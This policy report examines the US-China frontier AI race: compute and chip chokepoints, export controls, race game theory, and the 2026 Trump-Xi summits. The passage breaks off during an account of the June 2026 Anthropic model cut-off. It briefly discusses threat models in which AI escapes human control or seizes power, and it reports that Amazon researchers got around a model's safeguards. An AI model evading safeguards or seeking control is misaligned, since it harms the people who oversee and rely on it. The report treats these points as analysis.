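# The US–China frontier AI race and whether other states can influence it

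## What frontier AI requires and which countries have it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, work on research problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. The leading American developers are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba and DeepSeek. Both governments regard leadership in the technology as a source of economic and military power, and commentators usually describe the resulting competition as a race. This report examines whether other governments, which will have to live with the outcome, can influence it.

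Whether other states can influence the race depends partly on whether they have something American and Chinese developers need. Those that do have at least a starting point for bargaining, and the rest have to find another way to exert influence.

### The inputs to a frontier model

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of text, images and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. They do this on specialised chips, often tens or hundreds of thousands of them connected in data centres. The computing power these chips provide is usually called "compute". Developers need compute to train a model and additional compute to run it for customers.

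*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It contained 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, as much electricity as 250,000 households. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, while their cost and power needs doubled roughly every year. If those trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to limit growth more than chips or money. Data centres of all kinds consumed 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024, compared with 140 in China, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*.

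Most of the money goes into fixed costs. Serving a model costs more as more people use it, but training one costs the same however many people use it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses this point to argue that smaller countries should pool their resources. It projected that the cost of the most expensive single training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for new runs. Private companies cover nearly all of this. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, Washington spent $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A foreign government that wants to influence the race therefore has to influence companies as well as other governments.

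Researchers are harder to count by country. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or now work in a country other than those two. But that figure includes people whose home countries don't benefit from their work, such as a Canadian who has spent a decade at a laboratory in California. Skilled people do seem to be a separate requirement from chips and data. Abecassis and colleagues cite Meta, which had plenty of both and still struggled to reach the frontier. Most of the data developers use is public text from the internet. Experts write, label or correct the expensive data by hand, and companies usually keep it private.

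### How an AI chip comes about

Chips involve more countries than any other input. American companies lead in design. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, forming the circuits on silicon wafers with machines that very few firms can build. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer. Japanese and American firms provide other important tools, and Japanese firms also supply many of the materials. South Korean firms lead in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. The last step, advanced packaging, joins processor and memory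 into one unit, and nearly all of it happens in Taiwan. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore converts chip sales into quantities of wafers, memory and packaging in its *AI chip components documentation*.

Several of these steps are chokepoints because few firms can perform them and nobody can replace those firms quickly. China depends on some of the same suppliers. The Netherlands and Japan remained its main foreign sources of critical chipmaking machines in 2025, according to customs data reported in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. China has its own chip designer, Huawei, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in compute.

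### Who holds how much

Some chips are much more powerful than others, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same total performance. The table uses this unit once, for a count from October 2025. The table's figures for private investment and notable models come from *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings.

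| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | US to China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| H100-equivalents counted, October 2025 | 1,079,000 | 231,000 | 79,000 (G7 without the US) | 4.7 to 1 | Abecassis and colleagues |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $286 billion | $12.4 billion | no figure | 23 to 1 | Brookings |
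| Expected AI infrastructure spending, 2025 | over $300 billion | nearly $100 billion | no figure | 3 to 1 | Abecassis and colleagues |
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 8 (South Korea) | 1.7 to 1 | Brookings |

The top row has the newest figures, which Epoch AI published on 27 October 2026 using customs records and estimates of Chinese production. The American share is still growing. The United States accounted for 78 per cent of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number. If those chips deliver 10 per cent of the performance, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. China has three of the 60 biggest AI data centres, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. A large Huawei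 centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The often-quoted October 2025 count gives the United States nearly 14 times the compute of the other six G7 members together, and China almost three times as much as those six. But it covers only the machines that researchers could identify from public information. Pilz and colleagues, who built the underlying dataset, estimated that they had captured 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. The figures for the United States, China and the other six G7 members add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million, so the absolute numbers are far too low. The shares could still be right if the missing machines resemble the known ones, but there is some reason to doubt that for China, because the Federal Reserve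 (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in this data are lower bounds.

Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that this would be about a third of all Chinese compute. It used two methods, one based on reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on the resale market inside China, and their results largely overlapped. The estimate implies a Chinese total of roughly two million, which is almost nine times the October 2025 count and about 12 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total. That share is close to the 15 per cent that Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gave for May 2025 and the 10 per cent in its newer estimate. China and the rest of the world therefore both have much more compute than the older count suggests.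 The fall in China's share from 15 to 10 per cent may reflect only a change of method.

The location of chips is also a poor guide to who uses them, because customers can rent chips in another country through cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they work with, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of this compute probably serves other users. National totals therefore measure a country's general capacity better than its share of frontier compute, which is even more concentrated. In an August 2026 chart of the compute behind frontier models in Epoch AI's database, the writer Dror Poleg found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

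Investment figures vary even more with the method. Brookings cautions that the $12.4 billion for China leaves out much state-directed funding, which helps to explain why the US-to-China ratio is 23 to 1 for private investment but only about 3 to 1 for infrastructure. Company plans still suggest a wide gap. Alibaba intends to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The exact ratio hardly matters for other countries. The European Union's programme for large AI computing sites, or gigafactories, aims for about €30 billion of public and private money in total, while five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

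China comes closest to the United States in its number of notable models, which is also the only measure on which South Korea appears. This count is the weakest evidence about the frontier, because a model can be notable without being among the best and because the numbers come from South Korea's own science ministry.

### Middle powers

In this report, a middle power is a state with real economic or technical weight that hosts no leading frontier developer. The term is disputed. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that scholars of international relations have never agreed on whether to define it by military strength, regional influence, behaviour in international bodies or a country's self-description. Writers on AI often use it to mean the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.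 Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which are drafting significant rules for AI, and they define the group by the absence of a frontier developer. They take their threshold from a Californian law that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, train general-purpose models but fall below the threshold on estimated compute. Abecassis and colleagues prefer "bridge powers", which suits their argument that these countries could reach the frontier together.

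Other governments can be grouped by what they could use to influence the race. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply parts of the chip chain. The Gulf states offer sites, energy and capital for data centres, and Malaysia offers sites. The European Union and India are markets that developers want to keep, and the EU also makes trade and technology rules for its 27 member states. Britain has a technical institute that tests frontier models before and after release. Several other governments have founded similar bodies, but Schwab and colleagues find that almost all of these lack the power to act on their results. Many countries belong to more than one group. Japan, for example, supplies chipmaking tools, buys a great deal of AI and runs an institute. Most states belong to none of these groups and are left with diplomacy, their votes in international organisations and whatever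 they can do jointly with other countries.

Whether a country has part of the AI supply chain can depend on whether one counts its companies or its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps 47 countries and territories across 14 layers of the chain, and counts the activities of companies headquartered in a country separately from production on its territory. Swiss companies occupy nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies occupy one position, and Vietnam's territory hosts four. Neither kind of link proves that the government controls the activity. A Gulf state, for example, may have little say over a data centre on its territory that an American company owns, fills with American chips and rents to American developers.

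### What counts as influence

Testing a claim of influence means asking whether an American or Chinese developer or government acted differently than it otherwise would have, whether another state caused the difference, and what the difference affected. That may be the pace of AI (how fast frontier capabilities advance), its direction (what kinds of AI developers build, with what safeguards and for what uses), or only access (who gets to use models and chips that would have existed anyway).

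It is often hard to tell whether a state caused a change in what developers do. If a chipmaking country forbids sales to China because Washington pressed it to, Chinese developers train with fewer chips, but most of the influence is American. If a foreign law requires a safety test that a company had already planned to run, the law hasn't changed what the company does. When a developer withholds a product from one market, people there notice at once, but the model itself may be identical everywhere else. Influence can also speed up the race. A government that offers cheap power and capital to an American developer short of both may well have more effect on the pace of AI than one that passes a law to restrain it.

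Much of the writing on "middle power agency" is about how a country can protect itself from the race or profit from it, rather than how it can influence it. The Brookings study, for example, recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea build up industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, so that dependence on foreign systems does not become "subordination". That danger is real. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country with its own fallback systems would have suffered less, but those systems would not by themselves have changed what the US government or Anthropic did.

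Self-protection might lead to influence, since a customer with an alternative can bargain harder. That link needs evidence in each case, and self-protection can instead strengthen the country that supplies the technology. Noetra, the Japanese industrial AI venture that Brookings presents as a promising start, plans to run on about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, America's leading chip designer. If Japan's bid for greater independence affects the race in the near term, it will do so by adding to Nvidia's revenue.

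## How the United States and China compete and negotiate

What another state can influence depends partly on what Washington and Beijing are each trying to achieve, and their aims differ.

### What each side is trying to win

American policy focuses on having the most capable models first. Many leaders of American AI companies believe that models will keep improving predictably as developers add compute and data. If they are right, according to Segal, models could reach superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in virtually every field, within three to five years. Some strategists think that the first state to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could overpower all rivals. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop superintelligence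 first. Segal thinks superintelligence may not arrive that soon, but he still wants American policy to protect the country's lead.

The Trump administration now calls AI as a whole "super intelligence", or SI. Trump argued for unrestricted AI development to keep America's lead when he received Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

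Chinese developers also compete in other ways, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. One contest is over adoption, where the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and software agents by 2027. Another is robotics, where China installed more industrial robots in 2024 than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Chinese companies also release cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Beijing uses open-source AI to court other countries, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A country that does well in these contests could gain a great deal from AI without having the best model.

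It is hard to tell how much China chose this strategy and how much the chip shortage forced it. The amount of chip smuggling suggests that some people in China badly want more compute. A White House memo also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). But Bessent says that Chinese buyers have ordered few of the best chips Washington allows them, because China is trying to build its own. This is consistent with the government putting independence ahead of speed while at least some Chinese companies want both. Segal also describes a military side to adoption, a decade-old policy of "military-civil fusion" that speeds technologies such as AI to the Chinese armed forces.

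Chinese officials now also treat the loss of human control over AI as a danger. In September 2024, a government standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes the risk that AI could one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Xi said in September and November 2026 that AI must remain under human control, but this was little change from China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which used nearly the same phrase.

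The framework does not bind any developer. China is also behind at the frontier, so it would gain from restraint that slowed the United States, even if its officials fully believe the warning.

### The race as a game

The United States and China can be modeled as each choosing whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Many people treat this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both held back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too.

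| What the two states do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

The trust-dilemma payoffs come from Katzke and Futerman. The last column changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 2 to 12. With that change, a state does better by racing whether it expects its rival to hold back (12 instead of 10) or to race (1 instead of 0). In the trust dilemma, a state that races against a restrained rival gets 2 instead of 10, so neither state is tempted to cheat. A race can still start out of fear, because a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0.

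Katzke and Futerman argue that winning alone would be worth little. They start from what advocates of racing already believe: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve too fast for rivals to follow and defeat their nuclear deterrents. But a nuclear-armed rival that saw such a project coming would have good reason to attack the data centres or steal the model.

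Katzke and Futerman find problems with all three ways an American project could avoid this danger. China might fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. China might not notice the project, but the project's size makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, which implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

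The United States would face danger even if it won the race unopposed. Very rapid improvement in AI leaves little time to work out how to control it, and a system that could defeat China's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. If the controls did work, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over China. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

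This argument is aimed at people who accept its starting assumptions, and it includes no claim about how likely a loss of control is. A government that is confident it can control its own system, and doubts that any rival would dare to attack, will value winning alone much more highly. If it values winning alone more than mutual restraint, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. So is a government that wants dominance for its own sake.

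Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a cautious government could still decide to race. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will race. An agreement that cut the second risk to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

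Even in a trust dilemma, each side needs some confidence that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could provide enough even if they were far from perfect. Under their payoffs, if *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Holding back is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one in nine.

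That low threshold depends on scoring defeat (0) only slightly below a mutual race (1). A state that expects defeat to mean permanent subjection might score it at −100, and would need to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race, with its risk of war and runaway AI, also belongs near −100, which would bring the threshold back down. The threshold therefore depends largely on whether governments fear the race about as much as they fear losing it.

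Each side's ability to see what the other is doing also matters. Arms control often fails because inspections that would prove compliance would also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and would be distinguishable from ordinary civilian AI. They accept that more efficient or more dispersed training would make compliance harder to check.

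The claim that such a project would be distinguishable from ordinary commercial work looks doubtful in 2026. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their frontier models to the public, and a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are serving customers or training the next model. The table also treats each country as a single actor. In the United States, private companies build the systems and know the most about them, so Washington would have to restrain those companies before it could promise anything to Beijing.

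If AI improves gradually, neither game describes the situation well. Katzke and Futerman accept that rivals could then keep up by developing their own AI and spreading it through their economies. Being second would be tolerable, and China's emphasis on adoption would make sense.

### Chips and rare earths

While they discuss restraint, both governments use export controls, rules that ban sales abroad or require a license for them, to pressure each other. In October 2022 the Biden administration largely barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it pressed allies to restrict their own equipment exports. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the administration tightened the limits to cover those chips, and in December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

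Trump has changed direction on chip exports several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, and in July it let them resume. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. According to Bessent, the H200 was still the best chip Chinese buyers could license in November 2026.

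On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. AsiaOne reports that the new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Renting had been a way round the earlier rules, since Chinese developers could use it to train models on chips outside China.

These reversals reflect two conflicting aims. Withholding chips slows Chinese developers now, while selling chips brings in money and keeps those developers dependent on American suppliers. Bessent spoke of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the restrictions, but later played down those differences. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argue that further curbs will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The small number of H200 orders suggests that the move towards self-sufficiency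 continues even when Washington relaxes the rules, although Bessent thinks China's own chips are many years behind.

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets, weapons and some chipmaking equipment. China refines most of the world's supply. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by imposing export controls on rare earths, which cut deliveries to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

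China's rare-earth controls won it a concession on technology. In a deal that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in autumn 2025, Washington suspended for one year a rule extending its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In return, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths.

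It doesn't seem to have done so. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said only that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, neodymium and other minerals. In September the White House said the two sides were still working to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels". The dispute was still unresolved in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

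This is strong evidence that a supplier that controls a chokepoint can change American technology policy. But the supplier was China, which can absorb far more retaliation than the Netherlands or South Korea.

### The three meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Both governments reported some of the results on AI, but only a single American official reported others.

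Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two leaders agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The White House's published list of results included aircraft, beef and rare earths but did not mention AI. The talks would be the first on AI between the two countries under Trump, after Biden's officials held one round in Geneva in 2024. Such talks can help a country compete as well as restrain the competition. Former American officials told Chow that the new talks would give Washington a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities.

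The first session of the AI talks took place in September, shortly before Xi travelled to Washington. The two delegations held it during their wider trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This gives AI a place in an established negotiation, but a collapse of the trade truce could also end the AI talks. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

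On the morning of the Washington meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi said the same day that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two statements are compatible only because Xi proposed no specific limit.

The summit produced the firmest result of the year. On 26 September both governments announced they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also scheduled an AI dialogue for November, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese state media still wrote "artificial intelligence" in November.

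If an AI system built in one country caused serious damage in the other, an incident channel could allow a quick explanation, which might stop the victim from treating an accident as an attack. But the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The November dialogue had not yet taken place when that article appeared on the 17th. Bessent expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

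The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added they "didn't get into the definition" of that minimum. On the same day, according to BigGo Finance, he said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology.

The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua mentions no agreement on guardrails.

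It also omits military AI, which Bessent presented the next day as a major achievement of the trip. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" involving superintelligence. Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that neither country would launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. Under that promise, a drone could still choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation.

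Biden and Xi made a similar pledge in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that commitment. The new promise would reach much further if Beijing confirmed Bessent's account, but by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

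Neither government has announced anything that would limit what American or Chinese companies may train, so the meetings have had no visible effect on the pace of AI development. The military pledge could influence the direction of that development, since it concerns how armed forces use AI. The incident channel deals with accidents after they happen.

### Where the two leaders need other countries

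The United States and China run the incident channel and the AI dialogue between themselves, and they need no other country's permission to extend the trade truce or restrict what they sell each other. These decisions can hurt countries that had no part in them, as happened when China cut its rare earth exports.

The United States and China both have an enormous interest in Taiwan's chip factories. Xi and Trump discussed Taiwan in Shenzhen without Taiwan's participation. According to Xinhua, Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that his country did not support Taiwanese independence.

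The United States and China depend on other countries much more when they build AI or enforce their controls. American chip designers need Taiwanese factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory. The new American restrictions on rented computing power apply in foreign data centres, where host governments can make it easier or harder to identify Chinese customers. China can gain influence by giving away its open-weight models only if people in other countries use them.

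An agreement to hold back could give other states another way to influence the race. Katzke and Futerman include independent auditors among the ways to check compliance, and each side might accept inspectors from a third country more readily than inspectors from its rival. But Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on terms specific enough for inspectors to check, and they have not yet defined even the "minimum guardrails" that Trump described.

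## The view that other states are spectators

Many analysts think that countries outside the United States and China can only watch the race and live with the result. The 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi seem to fit this view, but they aren't enough to establish it, because both countries still depend on others. One argument for the view is based on the way AI research may speed itself up, and another on the politics of regulating foreign companies. The view was also tested in practice in June 2026, when Washington cut off foreigners' access to two leading models and its allies tried to regain it.

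### The argument from compounding leads

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, makes the more sweeping argument. It assumes that governments fail to set up any international mechanism that could prevent dangerous AI development, and that AI learns to do the work that now limits the speed of AI research. From then on, a country's progress in every strategic field depends on how good its best AI is at improving AI. The country with the best system improves it fastest, so its lead grows, and it can eventually turn that lead into overwhelming military power.

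The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. A leader is six months ahead of its rival, and both have so far done research at the same speed. The leader has just reached the level at which a developer's own AI makes its research four times faster. The table shows progress in months of research at the original speed.

| Months since the leader's research sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
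|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 12 | 54 | 30 | 24 |

In the first six months the leader does two years' worth of research and the rival does six months' worth, so the gap quadruples. The rival's AI then reaches the same level and the gap stops growing. A middle power that started two years behind would be eight years' worth of research behind by the time its own research sped up.

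In time, though, the rival is never more than six months behind. At month 12 it reaches the level the leader had reached at month 6. If each improvement in AI sped up research further, the gap in capability would keep widening, but the delay would stay the same as long as both developers followed the same path. A leader that wants to dominate therefore has to use its advantage within those six months or find a way to hold the rival back. The example leaves out theft, copying and chip shortages, and it is an open question whether real leads grow like this.

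If the superpowers race, Amadori and colleagues expect one of three outcomes. One superpower may achieve permanent dominance. A superpower that sees it is about to lose may attack its rival's AI programme while it still can, which would start a major war. Or the developers may lose control of their AI, which could lead to human extinction. Katzke and Futerman describe much the same dangers and conclude that the superpowers have good reason to hold back, but Amadori and colleagues expect them to race anyway unless an international mechanism stops them.

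Middle powers have little influence over which outcome occurs. They are too weak to compete, and Amadori and colleagues think none of them can reliably deter a superpower alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them if AI development went too far. A superpower might well doubt this threat, because AI research has no obvious threshold for a strike and a government cannot carry out a nuclear strike by degrees.

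A middle power may therefore resort to what Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with one superpower and hoping that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps it under control, avoids a war with its rivals, and then respects the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it. Even if each of these four conditions had a 70 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones had been met, the wager would succeed only about one time in four.

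Amadori and colleagues are less definite about what happens if AI stops improving before it reaches this level, but they still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic influence if American or Chinese companies automate large parts of their economies. Segal is more cautious overall, and thinks AI sovereignty may prove a "pipe dream" for middle powers if frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI can speed up its own development.

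The weakest step in the paper's argument is its treatment of the chip suppliers. If a lead of six months can decide the race, a country that can delay one side by several years has enormous power over the result. If superintelligence is as close as many leaders of American AI companies believe, the race could end before the "handful of years" needed to replace a supplier have passed. The supplier might still be unable to withstand the superpower's retaliation, but that separate argument depends more on politics than on how fast AI improves. The paper's conclusion is also about middle powers acting alone, and the same researchers have since proposed that a coalition of them could force a halt.

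### Leicht's case against trying to steer development

Anton Leicht's early 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes the political argument. He addresses AI safety advocates, many of whom have tried to influence American and Chinese developers through middle powers. They have promoted safety laws in the EU and Britain, lobbied governments to press Washington and Beijing, and sought signatures for an international treaty. Leicht thinks this approach was always flawed and is now untenable.

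Leicht begins with salience, the attention voters and leaders pay to an issue. A government with a large market can regulate foreign companies most easily when few people are paying attention. Mid-level officials settle the details, companies build their procedures around the new rules, and by the time opponents organise, the rules are hard to remove. He suggests that the EU's data protection law (GDPR) may have succeeded this way. But each new law of this kind meets resistance sooner, and presidents and prime ministers now pay attention to AI.

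Attention in Washington also makes retaliation more likely. A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the American government for help, and European governments must then decide whether the rule is worth a fight. Leicht expects the EU to back down in such cases, so he doubts it will seriously enforce its AI Act against frontier developers. He doesn't expect a Democratic president to welcome foreign regulation of American AI companies either. He is just as sceptical of the United Nations, which has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.

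Even a government that could withstand retaliation would need a reason to risk it. Safer frontier models would benefit the whole world, but the country that pushed for them would take the risk alone. A middle power also has limited influence in Washington and many other uses for it. Leicht thinks advocates who ask for this sacrifice appear to put a global cause ahead of their own country, and so lose influence over policies where they could do some good, such as defences against criminals who use AI. They also harm their allies in the United States, where opponents can dismiss AI safety rules as a European import.

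Some advocates answer that preventing a catastrophe is in every country's national interest. Leicht acknowledges this but says that nobody has had much success persuading governments of it. His evidence is mostly his reading of the political mood, and the claim about lost credibility is especially hard to check. Advocates may be losing influence simply because governments care more about economic growth and defence than they used to. If so, advocates would gain little by changing their message.

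Leicht concedes that countries with strong positions in the semiconductor supply chain have "real leverage" over AI development, but he writes that using it would be "economically suicidal". He fears they might use it anyway if the next few years go badly enough for them. This suggests that a threat to use it is most believable from a desperate government, because a country that is doing well has too much to lose. Leicht sees that situation as a danger to avoid, and would rather middle powers pursue their own interests and grow stronger, after which they might be able to influence AI development again.

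### The cut-off of June 2026

If the spectator view is right, US allies should fail when they ask Washington for something it doesn't want to give. In June 2026, they asked Washington for access to Anthropic's best models.

Foreign access had been growing earlier that month. In April Anthropic had given about 50 organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. On 2 June Anthropic extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also offered the EU access after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

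On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The order led Anthropic to shut both models down for everyone.

The complaint behind the order came from Amazon, an American company. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic objected that weaker models already on the market could find the same software flaws. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the order would force the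 models offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told him that this was the goal. If that account is right, the ban on foreigners was largely a legal means of withdrawing the models from everyone.

Allied governments protested within days. Britain spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but Britain got no special treatment. An American official told the New York Post that exempting any other country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

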